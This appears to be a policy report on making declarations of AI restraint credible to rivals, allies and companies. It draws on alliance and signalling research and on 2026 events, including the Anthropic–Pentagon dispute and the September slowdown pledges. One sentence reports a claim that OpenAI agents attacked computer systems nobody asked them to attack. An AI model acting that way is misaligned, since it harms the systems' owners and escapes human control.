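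Opposition at home might help a leader who declares restraint, because defying it shows that he means what he says. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on the Cold War, makes this argument and tests it on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, covering arms control, troop reductions and de-escalation. It finds that American policymakers believed a signal when Soviet leaders risked their own political position by going against the military or members of the elite and giving up some control over politics at home. Other sacrifices did not reliably convince them, perhaps because a leader can pass those on to the population but can't pass on the risk of losing power if the policy fails.

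The archival evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one country's judgement of one rival. Leaders who defy their generals may also be the ones who offer the most, so the effect of political risk is hard to isolate. The Arctic experiments loosely fit the argument, since doves face more resistance to peacemaking at home and foreigners believed them more. But the participants learned only about the Russian leader's reputation, not about any opposition to him, so they may have believed a dove simply because they expected him to want peace.

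A promise can also fail through involuntary defection, when a sincere leader cannot deliver it at home. A rival therefore cares about the chance that restraint will happen, which is the chance that the leader is sincere multiplied by the chance that a sincere leader can deliver. Suppose a politically safe promise looks 60 per cent likely to be sincere and, if it is, 90 per cent likely to survive at home. The rival can count on it 54 per cent of the time. A risky promise might look 90 per cent likely to be sincere but only 50 per cent likely to survive, which gives 45 per cent. The rival then has less reason to rely on the risky promise, even though defying the home audience makes the leader more believable. With sincerity at 90 per cent, the risky promise does better only if its chance of surviving at home is above 60 per cent.

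Political risk can also be high enough to keep a sincere government silent, as in subversion by a home audience. The risk therefore helps most when the leader has to fight for the policy and looks likely to win. On the scale, that means a promise somewhat below the home limit but close enough to provoke real opposition. A promise of 47.5 against a limit of 55 could qualify, if the rival can see that the limit is 55.

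## Weigh reassurance of the rival against alarm among allies

A state's promise of restraint can satisfy its own voters, legislators and generals and still unsettle allies that depend on that state for their defence. The problem is sharpest for the United States, which has promised to help defend more than fifty countries, some of them next to the rivals that an American declaration of restraint would aim to reassure.

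### The alliance dilemma

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, first printed in 1984, Snyder (2011) described how a state with allies must decide how firmly to support its ally and, at the same time, whether to be firm or conciliatory towards their common opponent. Firm support calms an ally's fear of abandonment, but a well-supported ally may take risks it would otherwise avoid and draw its protector into a war. Weaker support lowers that danger but leaves the ally unsure whether help would come. Conciliating the opponent can raise similar doubts, because the ally may suspect that its own interests will be bargained away next.

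A declaration of restraint on AI is a form of conciliation, so allies are likely to fear abandonment, though some may be more afraid of escalation. An ally that hosts American bases, for example, could worry that fast automated systems will escalate a clash before its own leaders have met, and would then welcome limits. *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma* (2024), which analysed a June 2023 survey in Australia, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, found signs of both fears about nuclear weapons. A drafter therefore has to find out which fear is stronger in each allied capital.

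Small changes in the perceived chance of American help can matter a great deal to an ally. Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, cites Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, who thought reassurance can be harder than deterrence. His rule of thumb was that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but the Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel safe. Suppose a limit on AI lowers the perceived chance of effective American help from 95 to 80 per cent. By Healey's rule, this would alarm the ally even though the rival would still be thoroughly deterred.

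### What an alarmed ally can do

An ally that fears abandonment can keep its options open, build systems of its own or try to stop the declaration.

Allies that hedge, or keep their options open, often leave it unclear which side they would take. *US allies' foreign policy alignment in an era of great power competition* (Lee, Yang and Son, 2025) reports a survey experiment run in South Korea in 2021. Respondents read that Washington had asked their country to join the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and that China was threatening economic retaliation. They then judged a leader's performance and competence. They judged the leader substantially more harshly for publicly siding with Washington and later backing out. Pro-American respondents accounted for most of this penalty, while those who favoured China tolerated the reversal or even rewarded it.

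Lee and colleagues infer that allied leaders hesitate before making commitments and find it hard to back out afterwards. If so, allies that doubt an AI declaration will show it mainly by not making new commitments, and the state that issued the declaration may not notice for years. For example, an ally might let a basing agreement stall or answer vaguely when asked to match American export controls.

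Allies can also arm themselves. In January 2023 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, said his country might need its own nuclear weapons or the return of American ones. Herzog and Sukin (2023) read his remark as a call for South Korea to be sure it can protect itself in *The Dueling Nuclear Nightmares Behind the South Korean President's Alarming Comments*. South Korea would have to leave or break the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build a bomb. No comparable treaty prevents an ally from training a frontier model or building autonomous weapons, although few allies have the computing power to match the leading American systems.

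Voters in the protecting state may not object to allies arming themselves. Kim and Huffmon (2025) ran two survey experiments with voters in South Carolina. Support for a South Korean nuclear weapon rose when respondents read that defending South Korea cost more, and also when they read about direct threats to American security. The higher cost did not change support for immediate American withdrawal. South Carolina voters are a narrow sample, but a president who told allies to build their own military AI might meet little resistance at home, even though the spread of such systems would undo some of the restraint.

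Lobbying is the cheapest response, and it can kill a declaration before the rival has heard it.

### The precedent of no first use

The best-documented lobbying of this kind concerns nuclear weapons. A no-first-use pledge is a promise never to use them before an opponent does. In a sole-purpose declaration, a country states that it keeps them only to deter and, if necessary, answer a nuclear attack. Either would weaken the threat of a nuclear response to a conventional, chemical or biological attack, and some American allies rely on that threat.

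The Obama administration considered sole purpose in 2010 but did not adopt it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, officials could still envision a narrow range of cases in which nuclear weapons might deter a non-nuclear attack. Obama looked at no first use again in 2016. In August of that year, *The Washington Post* reported that Japan, South Korea, Britain and France had privately raised concerns. It also reported that Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had told the American commander in the Pacific that a pledge would weaken deterrence of North Korea. Abe denied saying this. Some of Obama's advisers argued that a pledge would unnerve allies such as Japan and might tempt them towards nuclear weapons. Obama made no pledge, and the Trump administration rejected both policies in 2018.

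Joe Biden promised during his 2020 campaign to declare that deterring nuclear attack was the sole purpose of the American arsenal. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia were lobbying him not to change the policy. The following year he gave up the idea and approved a version of the Obama policy, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Policy Allows First Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

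The text appeared in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. *The United States has published its Nuclear Declaratory Policy* (2022) reproduces the main passage. Officials promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They listed four things that shape declaratory policy: the views of allies and partners, the threat, the likely perceptions of adversaries, and the aim of reducing risk. They examined no first use and sole purpose, and concluded that either would create "an unacceptable level of risk" because of the non-nuclear weapons that rivals were developing.

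A Pentagon official gave a fuller explanation in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy*. He said that sole purpose remained a goal and that the administration would work with allies on steps towards it, but that some non-nuclear attacks could have strategic effects, especially on allies and partners. The administration deliberately gave no examples of such attacks.

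Allied objections were probably not the only cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* blames renewed competition abroad and opposition from defence hawks at home. Officials who disliked the pledge for other reasons could also find it convenient to cite the allies. The episode is good evidence that allies lobby. But since neither president made the pledge, it provides almost no evidence about what allies do when lobbying fails, and nobody knows whether Japan would have armed itself or simply complained and adjusted.

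The nuclear case is also an imperfect guide to AI because allies have organised their defence around decades of American nuclear protection, whereas no American treaty promises anyone the protection of a frontier model. For that reason, allies should object less to restraint on AI. But a limit on developing AI gives them more to worry about than a no-first-use pledge does, because it changes what the government will be able to do in ten years, while the pledge changes only what the government says about an arsenal it keeps.

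The form of the argument does carry over. American officials justified keeping the nuclear threat by the broad kinds of attack it might deter, such as conventional, chemical or biological ones. For each proposed limit on AI, a drafter can ask more specifically which attack, on which ally, the capability would help to stop. There would be no serious answer for a promise not to use AI for domestic surveillance in peacetime, but Japanese officials would quickly offer one if the promise were to keep AI out of missile defence.

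### What reassures allied publics

Researchers have asked citizens of allied countries about nuclear guarantees far more often than about AI. The usual theory is that people want their country to have its own nuclear weapons when they doubt its protector. *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* (Sukin, 2020) proposed that a highly credible guarantee can have the same effect on some people. They believe the protector will act but fear it will miscalculate, either using nuclear weapons unnecessarily or escalating a crisis too fast, so they want their country to have its own weapons and more control.

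Her evidence includes a survey experiment in South Korea, which she summarises in *Explaining S. Koreans' Support of Nuclear Acquisition* (2021). She reports that South Koreans strongly supported a domestic nuclear option because of the American guarantee, and continued to support it despite the likely consequences. She also reports evidence of backfire from a British experiment. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey published in 2022, 71 per cent of South Koreans favoured building nuclear weapons, and support was higher among people who trusted the American commitment than among those who did not. This polling alone would be weak support for her theory, since hawkish people may well favour both the alliance and nuclear weapons.

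South Korean experts appear to differ from the public. *Breaking Bad* found that only 34 per cent of the country's foreign policy thinkers wanted their government to consider the nuclear option. In line with the conventional view, it predicts that support would rise dramatically if American commitments lost credibility. Because these experts advise ministers, a poll of the general public could mislead a drafter about how an allied government will react.

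A newer experiment, *Reassuring allies in times of crisis*, measured reassurance directly by asking South Koreans how safe they felt from North Korean military aggression. Conventional military signals, nuclear signals and diplomatic statements of support all made them feel significantly safer. The study contrasts these measures with American diplomatic proposals to North Korea. A declaration of restraint is more like a proposal to the rival than a show of force, so states would be unwise to expect the declaration itself to calm an ally, however warmly they word it. Troops, exercises and explicit statements of support have a better record of reassuring allies.

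If Sukin is right, what the limit covers also matters. A promise to keep AI away from decisions that could escalate a crisis might comfort people who fear that their protector is reckless, while a promise to stop developing a defensive system would alarm those who fear that it won't come to their aid. No experiment has yet tested this for AI.

### How support for an ally informs a rival

A rival can also learn from how an ally reacts. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, explains why in the case of promises to fight. In his model, a protégé is in dispute with a target, and a powerful third party may or may not be willing to defend the protégé. In one of his examples, these are Taiwan, China and the United States.

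1. The third party sends a message to both of the others, at no cost to itself.
2. The protégé demands a share of whatever is in dispute.
3. The target accepts or rejects the demand.
4. After a rejection, the protégé either fights or lives with the status quo.
5. If it fights, the third party decides whether to join in.

The winner of a war takes everything. Let p be the protégé's chance of winning alone, P its chance with help, c its cost of fighting and q its share under the status quo. Trager assumes that

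p − c < q < P − c,

so the protégé fights only if it expects support. He illustrates the model with P = 0.75, c = 0.01 and q = 0.7. Adding p = 0.4 completes an example. Fighting alone is then worth 0.39 to the protégé, less than the 0.7 it already has, and fighting with help is worth 0.74.

The third party wants the protégé to do well, but only the third party knows its own cost of war. If that cost is 0.2, it is resolved, because joining yields 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 and standing aside yields 0.4. If the cost is 0.9, it would stay out. The target's cost is also private. A resolved target has a cost of 0.01 and concedes at most 0.76 to a supported protégé, while an unresolved target has a cost of 0.25 and would concede everything.

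A protégé that expects support will risk demanding everything if the target is not too likely to be resolved. Support therefore raises the risk of war, and a third party that is bluffing must consider that its protégé would lose that war alone. Whether this deters it from bluffing depends on how likely the target is to be resolved. The table gives the third party's expected payoff from offering support, if the others believe the offer. Its payoff from keeping quiet is always 0.70.

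| Chance that the target is resolved | Payoff to a third party that would not fight | Payoff to a third party that would fight | Who offers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.82 | Both |
| 55% | 0.67 | 0.75 | Only the one that would fight |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.69 | Neither |

At 40 per cent the target will probably give in, so bluffing is worthwhile and an offer of support means nothing. At 70 per cent war is so likely that even a willing defender keeps quiet. Between 50 and about 67 per cent in this example, the target can believe what it hears.

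A third party can also be too strong for its offer of support to show that it means it. If P rose to 0.99, even a resolved target would gain nothing by resisting and would hand over everything. Every third party would then offer support, because doing so would carry no risk of war, and the target couldn't tell which ones meant it. A strong protégé also makes support harder to believe, because a bluffer worries less about leaving it to fight alone. In the example, the believable range shrinks as p rises and vanishes at p = 0.55.

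Trager's evidence comes from diplomatic documents of 1938 and 1939. British planners warned that a pact might encourage "an intransigent attitude" in Poland and Romania and so bring on a war before Britain was ready. In August 1939 Hitler wrongly inferred from Poland's behaviour that Britain would not defend it, arguing that the Poles would have been "cocky" if Britain had truly backed them. Trager does not say that this reasoning outweighed everything else, and he notes that nobody has yet tested the model's central predictions statistically.

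### The mirror case

In Trager's model, a false statement harms the third party more than a true one does. Trager does not extend the model to promises of restraint, but they could work similarly if losing an ally's confidence hurts an insincere sender more than a sincere one.

There is some reason to think it would, because a government that secretly means to keep competing needs its ally's bases, data and chip factories more than one that is really stepping back. The result is mutual discipline. In the earlier example, a sincere sender whose declaration is believed gains 4 from the rival and loses 1 with the ally, while a bluffer gains 2 and loses 3, so only the sincere sender gains overall.

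A declaration of restraint may be harder to make credible in a close race. A cheat that continues development while its rival pauses could gain 5. The loss from the ally's alarm would then have to be more than 5 for the cheat and less than 4 for the honest sender, which is a hard condition to meet.

An insincere sender can privately reassure its ally by inviting it into its laboratories and showing that the programme is still running, which an honest sender cannot do. If the insincere sender in the original example can win back a share s of the lost confidence this way, it gains from bluffing when 2 − 3(1 − s) is above zero, that is, when s exceeds one third. The rival should therefore discount allied complaints, which the sender and the ally could stage together, and watch what the ally buys.

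How much the rival learns from an ally's reaction depends on what else is worrying the ally. Suppose the rival thinks a declaration is as likely to be sincere as not. It sees a 60 per cent chance that the ally will start its own weapons programme if the declaration is sincere, and a 20 per cent chance if it is insincere and the ally knows this. If the programme begins, the rival raises its estimate that the declaration is sincere to 75 per cent. If it sees no programme, it lowers the estimate to 33 per cent. But if the ally already distrusts its protector for other reasons, the chances of a programme might be 80 and 70 per cent. A new programme would then raise the rival's estimate only to 53 per cent.

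An alarmed ally may accommodate the rival instead of arming itself. In Trager's model, a protégé that loses its backer's support stops making demands, as Czechoslovakia did in 1938. If an ally became more accommodating towards the rival after an AI declaration, that would also be evidence that the declaration is real, and the rival would welcome it. Trager cautions that a credible signal is not always worth sending, and here the sender could convince its rival completely but lose the alliance as a result.

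### What allies have said about AI

There has been little American restraint on AI, and allied governments have said little about it in public. In November 2026 Donald Trump rejected global regulation while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments had agreed in September to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Then, on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

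The clearest allied reaction came from Japan, which responded to the diplomacy as a whole. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had held a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint peace declaration that mentioned maintaining strategic stability. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, telephoned Trump to affirm that their countries would cooperate closely. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Wary of U.S., Russia, China Holding Regular Summits* (2026) that Tokyo feared such meetings might become regular, and quoted an official who was "relieved that nothing major was decided". The report did not mention AI, but it shows how Tokyo might receive a larger bargain.

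Allies are also likely to judge an AI understanding by the other issues negotiated alongside it. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* that after meeting Xi in May, Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and called it a negotiating chip. The September summit brought no public concession on Taiwan and no easing of export controls. But a government in Taipei or Tokyo that has seen one security promise treated this way may wonder which others are negotiable, and some of that suspicion will extend to a modest AI agreement reached in the same talks.

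European unease has had a different source. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) complained that neither Washington nor Beijing meant to slow down and that Europe was not part of the conversation. This is one economist's opinion, but it suggests that some people in allied countries would object less to American restraint than to hearing about it afterwards. Early consultation is an easy remedy.

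China watches how confident America's allies are. Takaichi had sought a formal meeting with Trump in Manila that November but got only a brief exchange over dinner. Global Times' *Japan's failed bid for formal US meeting 'reflects diplomatic anxiety'* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper article republished by a Chinese military website, quoted experts who took this as a sign of acute anxiety in Tokyo. The mirror case is therefore right that people on the rival's side study the ally's anxiety, but the conclusion they published was about Japan's dependence, not American sincerity.

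Japan's anxiety also had older causes. By July, Tokyo was already hoping for stronger American support against Chinese retaliation over comments about Taiwan, and analysts thought Washington had held back (The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026)). If Japan announced its own military AI programme, Beijing could not tell whether an American promise on AI had contributed to the decision. This is close to the case in which the rival's estimate moves only from 50 to 53 per cent.

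### When the ally's forces use the limited system

Some allies would have more than confidence at stake, because their own forces rely on American software. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system uses AI to combine battlefield data and help commanders find targets. If Washington declared limits on AI in targeting, NATO's planners would want to know immediately whether their headquarters could keep using it.

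How much a declaration of restraint alarms an ally depends on what the sender gives up. A limit on how American forces use a system leaves the ally free to use its own copy, but the two armies may then be unable to pass targets to each other in a joint operation. A limit on deployment in a region could remove protection that an ally there had counted on. A limit on development takes longer to affect the ally but is probably worse, since the system it bought stops improving while the rival's may keep improving. If the ally needs four years to field a replacement and the limit takes effect after one, it faces three years with an ageing system and would have good reason to lobby hard against the limit.

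Governments have dealt with a similar mismatch before. Many American allies joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States did not. Article 21 lets members take part in joint operations with non-members, even if those states might use the banned weapons. An AI declaration could similarly exempt allied forces. The exemption would please the ally, but the rival would see a neighbour still operating an American system.

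An ally that depends on the system can also judge the sender's honesty unusually well, because its technicians would notice if updates stopped or functions disappeared. If the ally then bought a replacement, that would give the rival better evidence of restraint than any statement from either foreign ministry.

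## Account for companies as listeners and as speakers

Private companies supply the software updates that an allied army would miss and most of the capability that a government gives up when it declares restraint on AI. Contractors also help to build nuclear weapons, but the government owns every warhead and no contractor can sell one to another customer. AI companies, by contrast, own the leading models and decide when to train the next one. A president can order the armed forces to stop using a system, but needs a law, a contract or the company's consent to stop the company from building a better one.

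A rival must therefore estimate whether companies will comply, as well as the leader's sincerity and strength at home. Suppose a limit on some training method works only if six firms observe it, and each is 90 per cent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all six comply is 53 per cent. The real figure is probably higher because firms watch one another and their decisions will tend to match, but for the same reason a single defection could lead the others to defect.

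Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state wants private experts who are both highly competent and easy to control, but can't maximize both. Under soft regulation, the state encourages voluntary codes, so it can promise a rival only what the firms have already offered. Under hard regulation, it sets binding rules and punishes violations, so it can promise more but may lose some of the firms' expertise. Johansen and Kruck expect hard regulation when a state badly needs both competence and control. In 2026 the US government used both methods on the same industry. The Pentagon insisted on its own terms with suppliers, while the White House left the companies to police their own safety.

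### What a firm does when it hears a pledge

A firm that hears a declaration of restraint will want to know how likely a binding rule is. Suppose it gains $1 billion over its competitors if it keeps investing in the restricted capability and no rule arrives, but loses $2 billion in wasted work if one does. The firm will expect to profit from continuing whenever it thinks the chance of a rule is below one in three. A pledge that firms don't expect to become binding therefore doesn't change their investment. A pledge with a distant start date may even speed up investment, because a system finished before that date may escape the limit.

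A firm that expects a rule may comply early to win over cautious customers, or lobby over the rule's definitions. A small change in the definition of a restricted model can be worth more to the firm than defeating the rule. Large firms sometimes lobby for stricter rules, which smaller competitors would find harder to afford.

A company could also train its next model through a subsidiary in a country that has promised nothing, and the rival would then face the same capability. Few places have enough chips for the largest training runs, which limits this option for now.

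A pledge that covers civilian models but exempts defence makes military contracts more attractive. Companies have changed their minds about such contracts before. Google let its part in the Pentagon's Project Maven lapse after staff protests in 2018 and ruled out work on weapons, then dropped that rule in 2025. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that later in 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. With four suppliers to choose from, the department may lose little when one refuses.

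### How a company becomes a second voice

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind belonged to the American company Alphabet, and Chinese military researchers took AlphaGo's victory as a measure of American state power. Patell and Guest quote Xiao's 2025 finding that these researchers saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities". They argue that a rival can believe a government has close links with its companies even where few exist.

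That evidence concerns one system and what a firm could build, not what the firm said. A rival might count a laboratory's breakthroughs as American power and still dismiss its promises as marketing. If so, companies can undo a government's declaration more easily than they can support it.

Companies can also support a government's promise of restraint. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, treats the pairing of public and private messages and actions as a powerful source of costly signals, meaning statements or acts with a price that an insincere sender would be less willing to pay. Suppose a government promises to stop buying a type of targeting software, and the supplier closes the product line and warns its shareholders to expect less revenue. The warning would lower the supplier's share price, and the supplier could face lawsuits if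 it were false. A prospectus that forecast rapid growth in the same software would undercut the promise, even if nobody at the company was thinking about foreign governments.

CSET warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may see the costs differently from governments or firms in other countries. If a laboratory delays a release by two months, it may lose a lot of business, but a foreign general may see only a late product.

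### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US government punished Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for insisting on limits that the government said it had no wish to cross. Anthropic was an established military supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that it had been the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. Its contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

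On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in either use. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei refused the department's terms the same day. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), he said the latest contract language made almost no progress on either use.

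Both sides thus disclaimed the disputed uses but disagreed about who should be able to enforce the limit. They may also have understood the limit differently, since Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the argument could rest on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" in practice. Anthropic complained that the compromise it was offered included legal wording that would let the department ignore the safeguards at will. As DW reported, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he wanted exceptions for a few uses he thought would undermine democratic values.

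Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's ruling, traces the Pentagon's decision to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised national-security work (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear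 the case.

The government's reasons are compatible with real restraint. A department that intends to keep humans in charge of weapons may still refuse to let a supplier judge its operations, or to depend on software that the supplier could change. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that the Pentagon is sincere about human control, and thinks a sincere Pentagon would refuse Anthropic's terms 70 per cent of the time and an insincere one 95 per cent. The refusal then lowers Beijing's estimate of sincerity to 42 per cent. If the Pentagon had accepted and published the terms, the estimate would have risen to 86 per cent. On these assumptions, the refusal is weak evidence of bad intentions, but the Pentagon gave up a rare chance to make Parnell's statement believable.

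The designation is harder to reconcile with restraint than the refusal is. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Instead it barred Anthropic's products from Defense Department work, and other suppliers could easily take that as a warning not to ask for similar limits. Under Katsas's reasoning, the motive could be more innocent, since a department that fears hidden changes to a model would want it out of every system.

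An ally that fears abandonment might be relieved that no company can hold back American forces. But if the Pentagon worries that a supplier could quietly alter a model, a Japanese or German ministry that buys American AI has at least as much reason to worry.

American opinion was more divided than the government's conduct suggests. The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, Catholic theologians, industry associations, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. People who file briefs are not a representative sample of the public, and many probably cared more about free speech or procurement law than about autonomous weapons. Still, a foreign government could see that part of the American defence establishment had sided with the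 company.

### The slowdown announcements of September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours.

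The commitments were narrower than the headlines suggested. On its own, Anthropic promised only to give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Limits on the speed of progress would need agreement among companies in democracies, with legal help from governments, and global limits would also need authoritarian governments to take part. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

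Altman instead promised safety cases. OpenAI now writes one, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any training run that it expects to raise capability significantly. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Evaluators and safety cases can both slow a company down, but neither commitment specified a pace of development.

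Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead of China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security. If the lead is six months and American firms halve their pace while Chinese firms keep theirs, the lead is gone in a year. Every Chinese advance shortens the possible slowdown, and in Beijing the offer can easily sound like a promise to hold back only while America stays ahead. Altman's emphasis was different. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) lists competition with China among the executives' reasons for urgency, but also quotes him as writing that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

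The US government did not adopt the slowdown. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", and on 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance admitted some concern about the risks but called the companies' pleas for regulation a bit of a "Trojan horse" (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026)). David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they wanted rules that favoured them.

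On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that called for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, records that Amodei considered it only a start, while Sacks treated the job as done. The accord gave the companies and the government a common text on auditing, but they disagreed as much as before about whether to slow down.

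On the Monday after Amodei's essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to it by saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Two days later, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) compared the companies' appeal with remarks by House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had rejected a moratorium because it would give China the advantage. The Chinese experts she quoted thought both positions served the same purpose of containing China.

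State media also examined the companies' business dealings. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge stock-market flotation, that the company was still signing enormous computing deals, and that OpenAI had just released a new model. It also noted his support for export controls on advanced chips. A state newspaper chooses its experts, and these articles don't reveal what Chinese officials privately believed. But any sceptical rival would compare the companies' words with their spending.

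Beijing could also distinguish the companies from the American government when it wanted to. Ten days after Guo's rebuke, Xi spoke in Washington of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Companies had meanwhile begun to address foreign governments directly. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Diplomats who had read Trump's post about guardrails nine days earlier had to decide whether to believe Trump or Altman.

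On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company mainly wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had started work by then. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than anything the firms offered in September, because idle weeks cost money in a close race. It may persuade American legislators more than Beijing, since stronger security also protects the American lead, and Amodei still wanted to keep the export controls.

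### Whether Chinese companies speak for the state

Foreign governments tend to treat Chinese companies as closer to the state than American companies, with some reason. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. Public descriptions of companies' work often match official language too. Four days after Guo called for open and inclusive development, Global Times presented Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download and adapt, as part of China's open approach.

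The companies' conduct fits less neatly. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest 2025 model, private, which might be expected of a firm that sells cloud services. The case of the robot maker Unitree is a more serious warning for anyone judging declarations of restraint. In 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and other manufacturers in promising not to arm their general-purpose robots. Two years later, Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree machine. Unitree denied selling to the military. A foreign government that had taken the company's promise as Chinese policy would have been badly misled.

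Ma's case shows that a Chinese founder can depart from official policy and that regulators may punish him for it. Chinese companies therefore have good reason to keep quiet when their interests conflict with the state's. Their public agreement with a Chinese declaration of restraint is weak evidence that the declaration is sincere, since they would probably express agreement either way. An American company's agreement has been stronger evidence because the company was free to object. If Washington penalizes companies for objecting, as it did Anthropic, foreign governments will have less reason to give weight to American companies' agreement.

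### Checks before publication

A drafter first needs a list of the companies that would have to change what they do. For a limit on military use, these are the current suppliers and any firm that could replace them. For a limit on frontier development, they are the laboratories able to train frontier models, and the chip makers and cloud providers whose sales would show whether anyone had slowed down. The six signatories of the September accord would not be enough, because they do not include Microsoft and Amazon, which run much of the computing.

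The drafter should then read what those companies have told people who can hold them to it, such as investors, customers and courts. If a company has forecast rapid growth in the restricted capability, a rival's analysts will find the contradiction. They will also find it if a company has set a condition that the government doesn't share, as Amodei did when he tied the slowdown to the American lead. Showing companies the text in advance helps, although it gives them time to lobby against it or leak it.

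Some contradictions will appear only after publication, so someone must have the authority to answer them. A contracting officer can renegotiate a supplier's terms, and a regulator can enforce a rule if one exists. But no US official can order an executive to withdraw an essay, and the California ruling shows that punishing a company for its opinions is legally risky. The government's own spokesperson has to make the correction, and should be ready to say within a day whether a company's conditions are also the government's.

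## Choose how precise the wording should be

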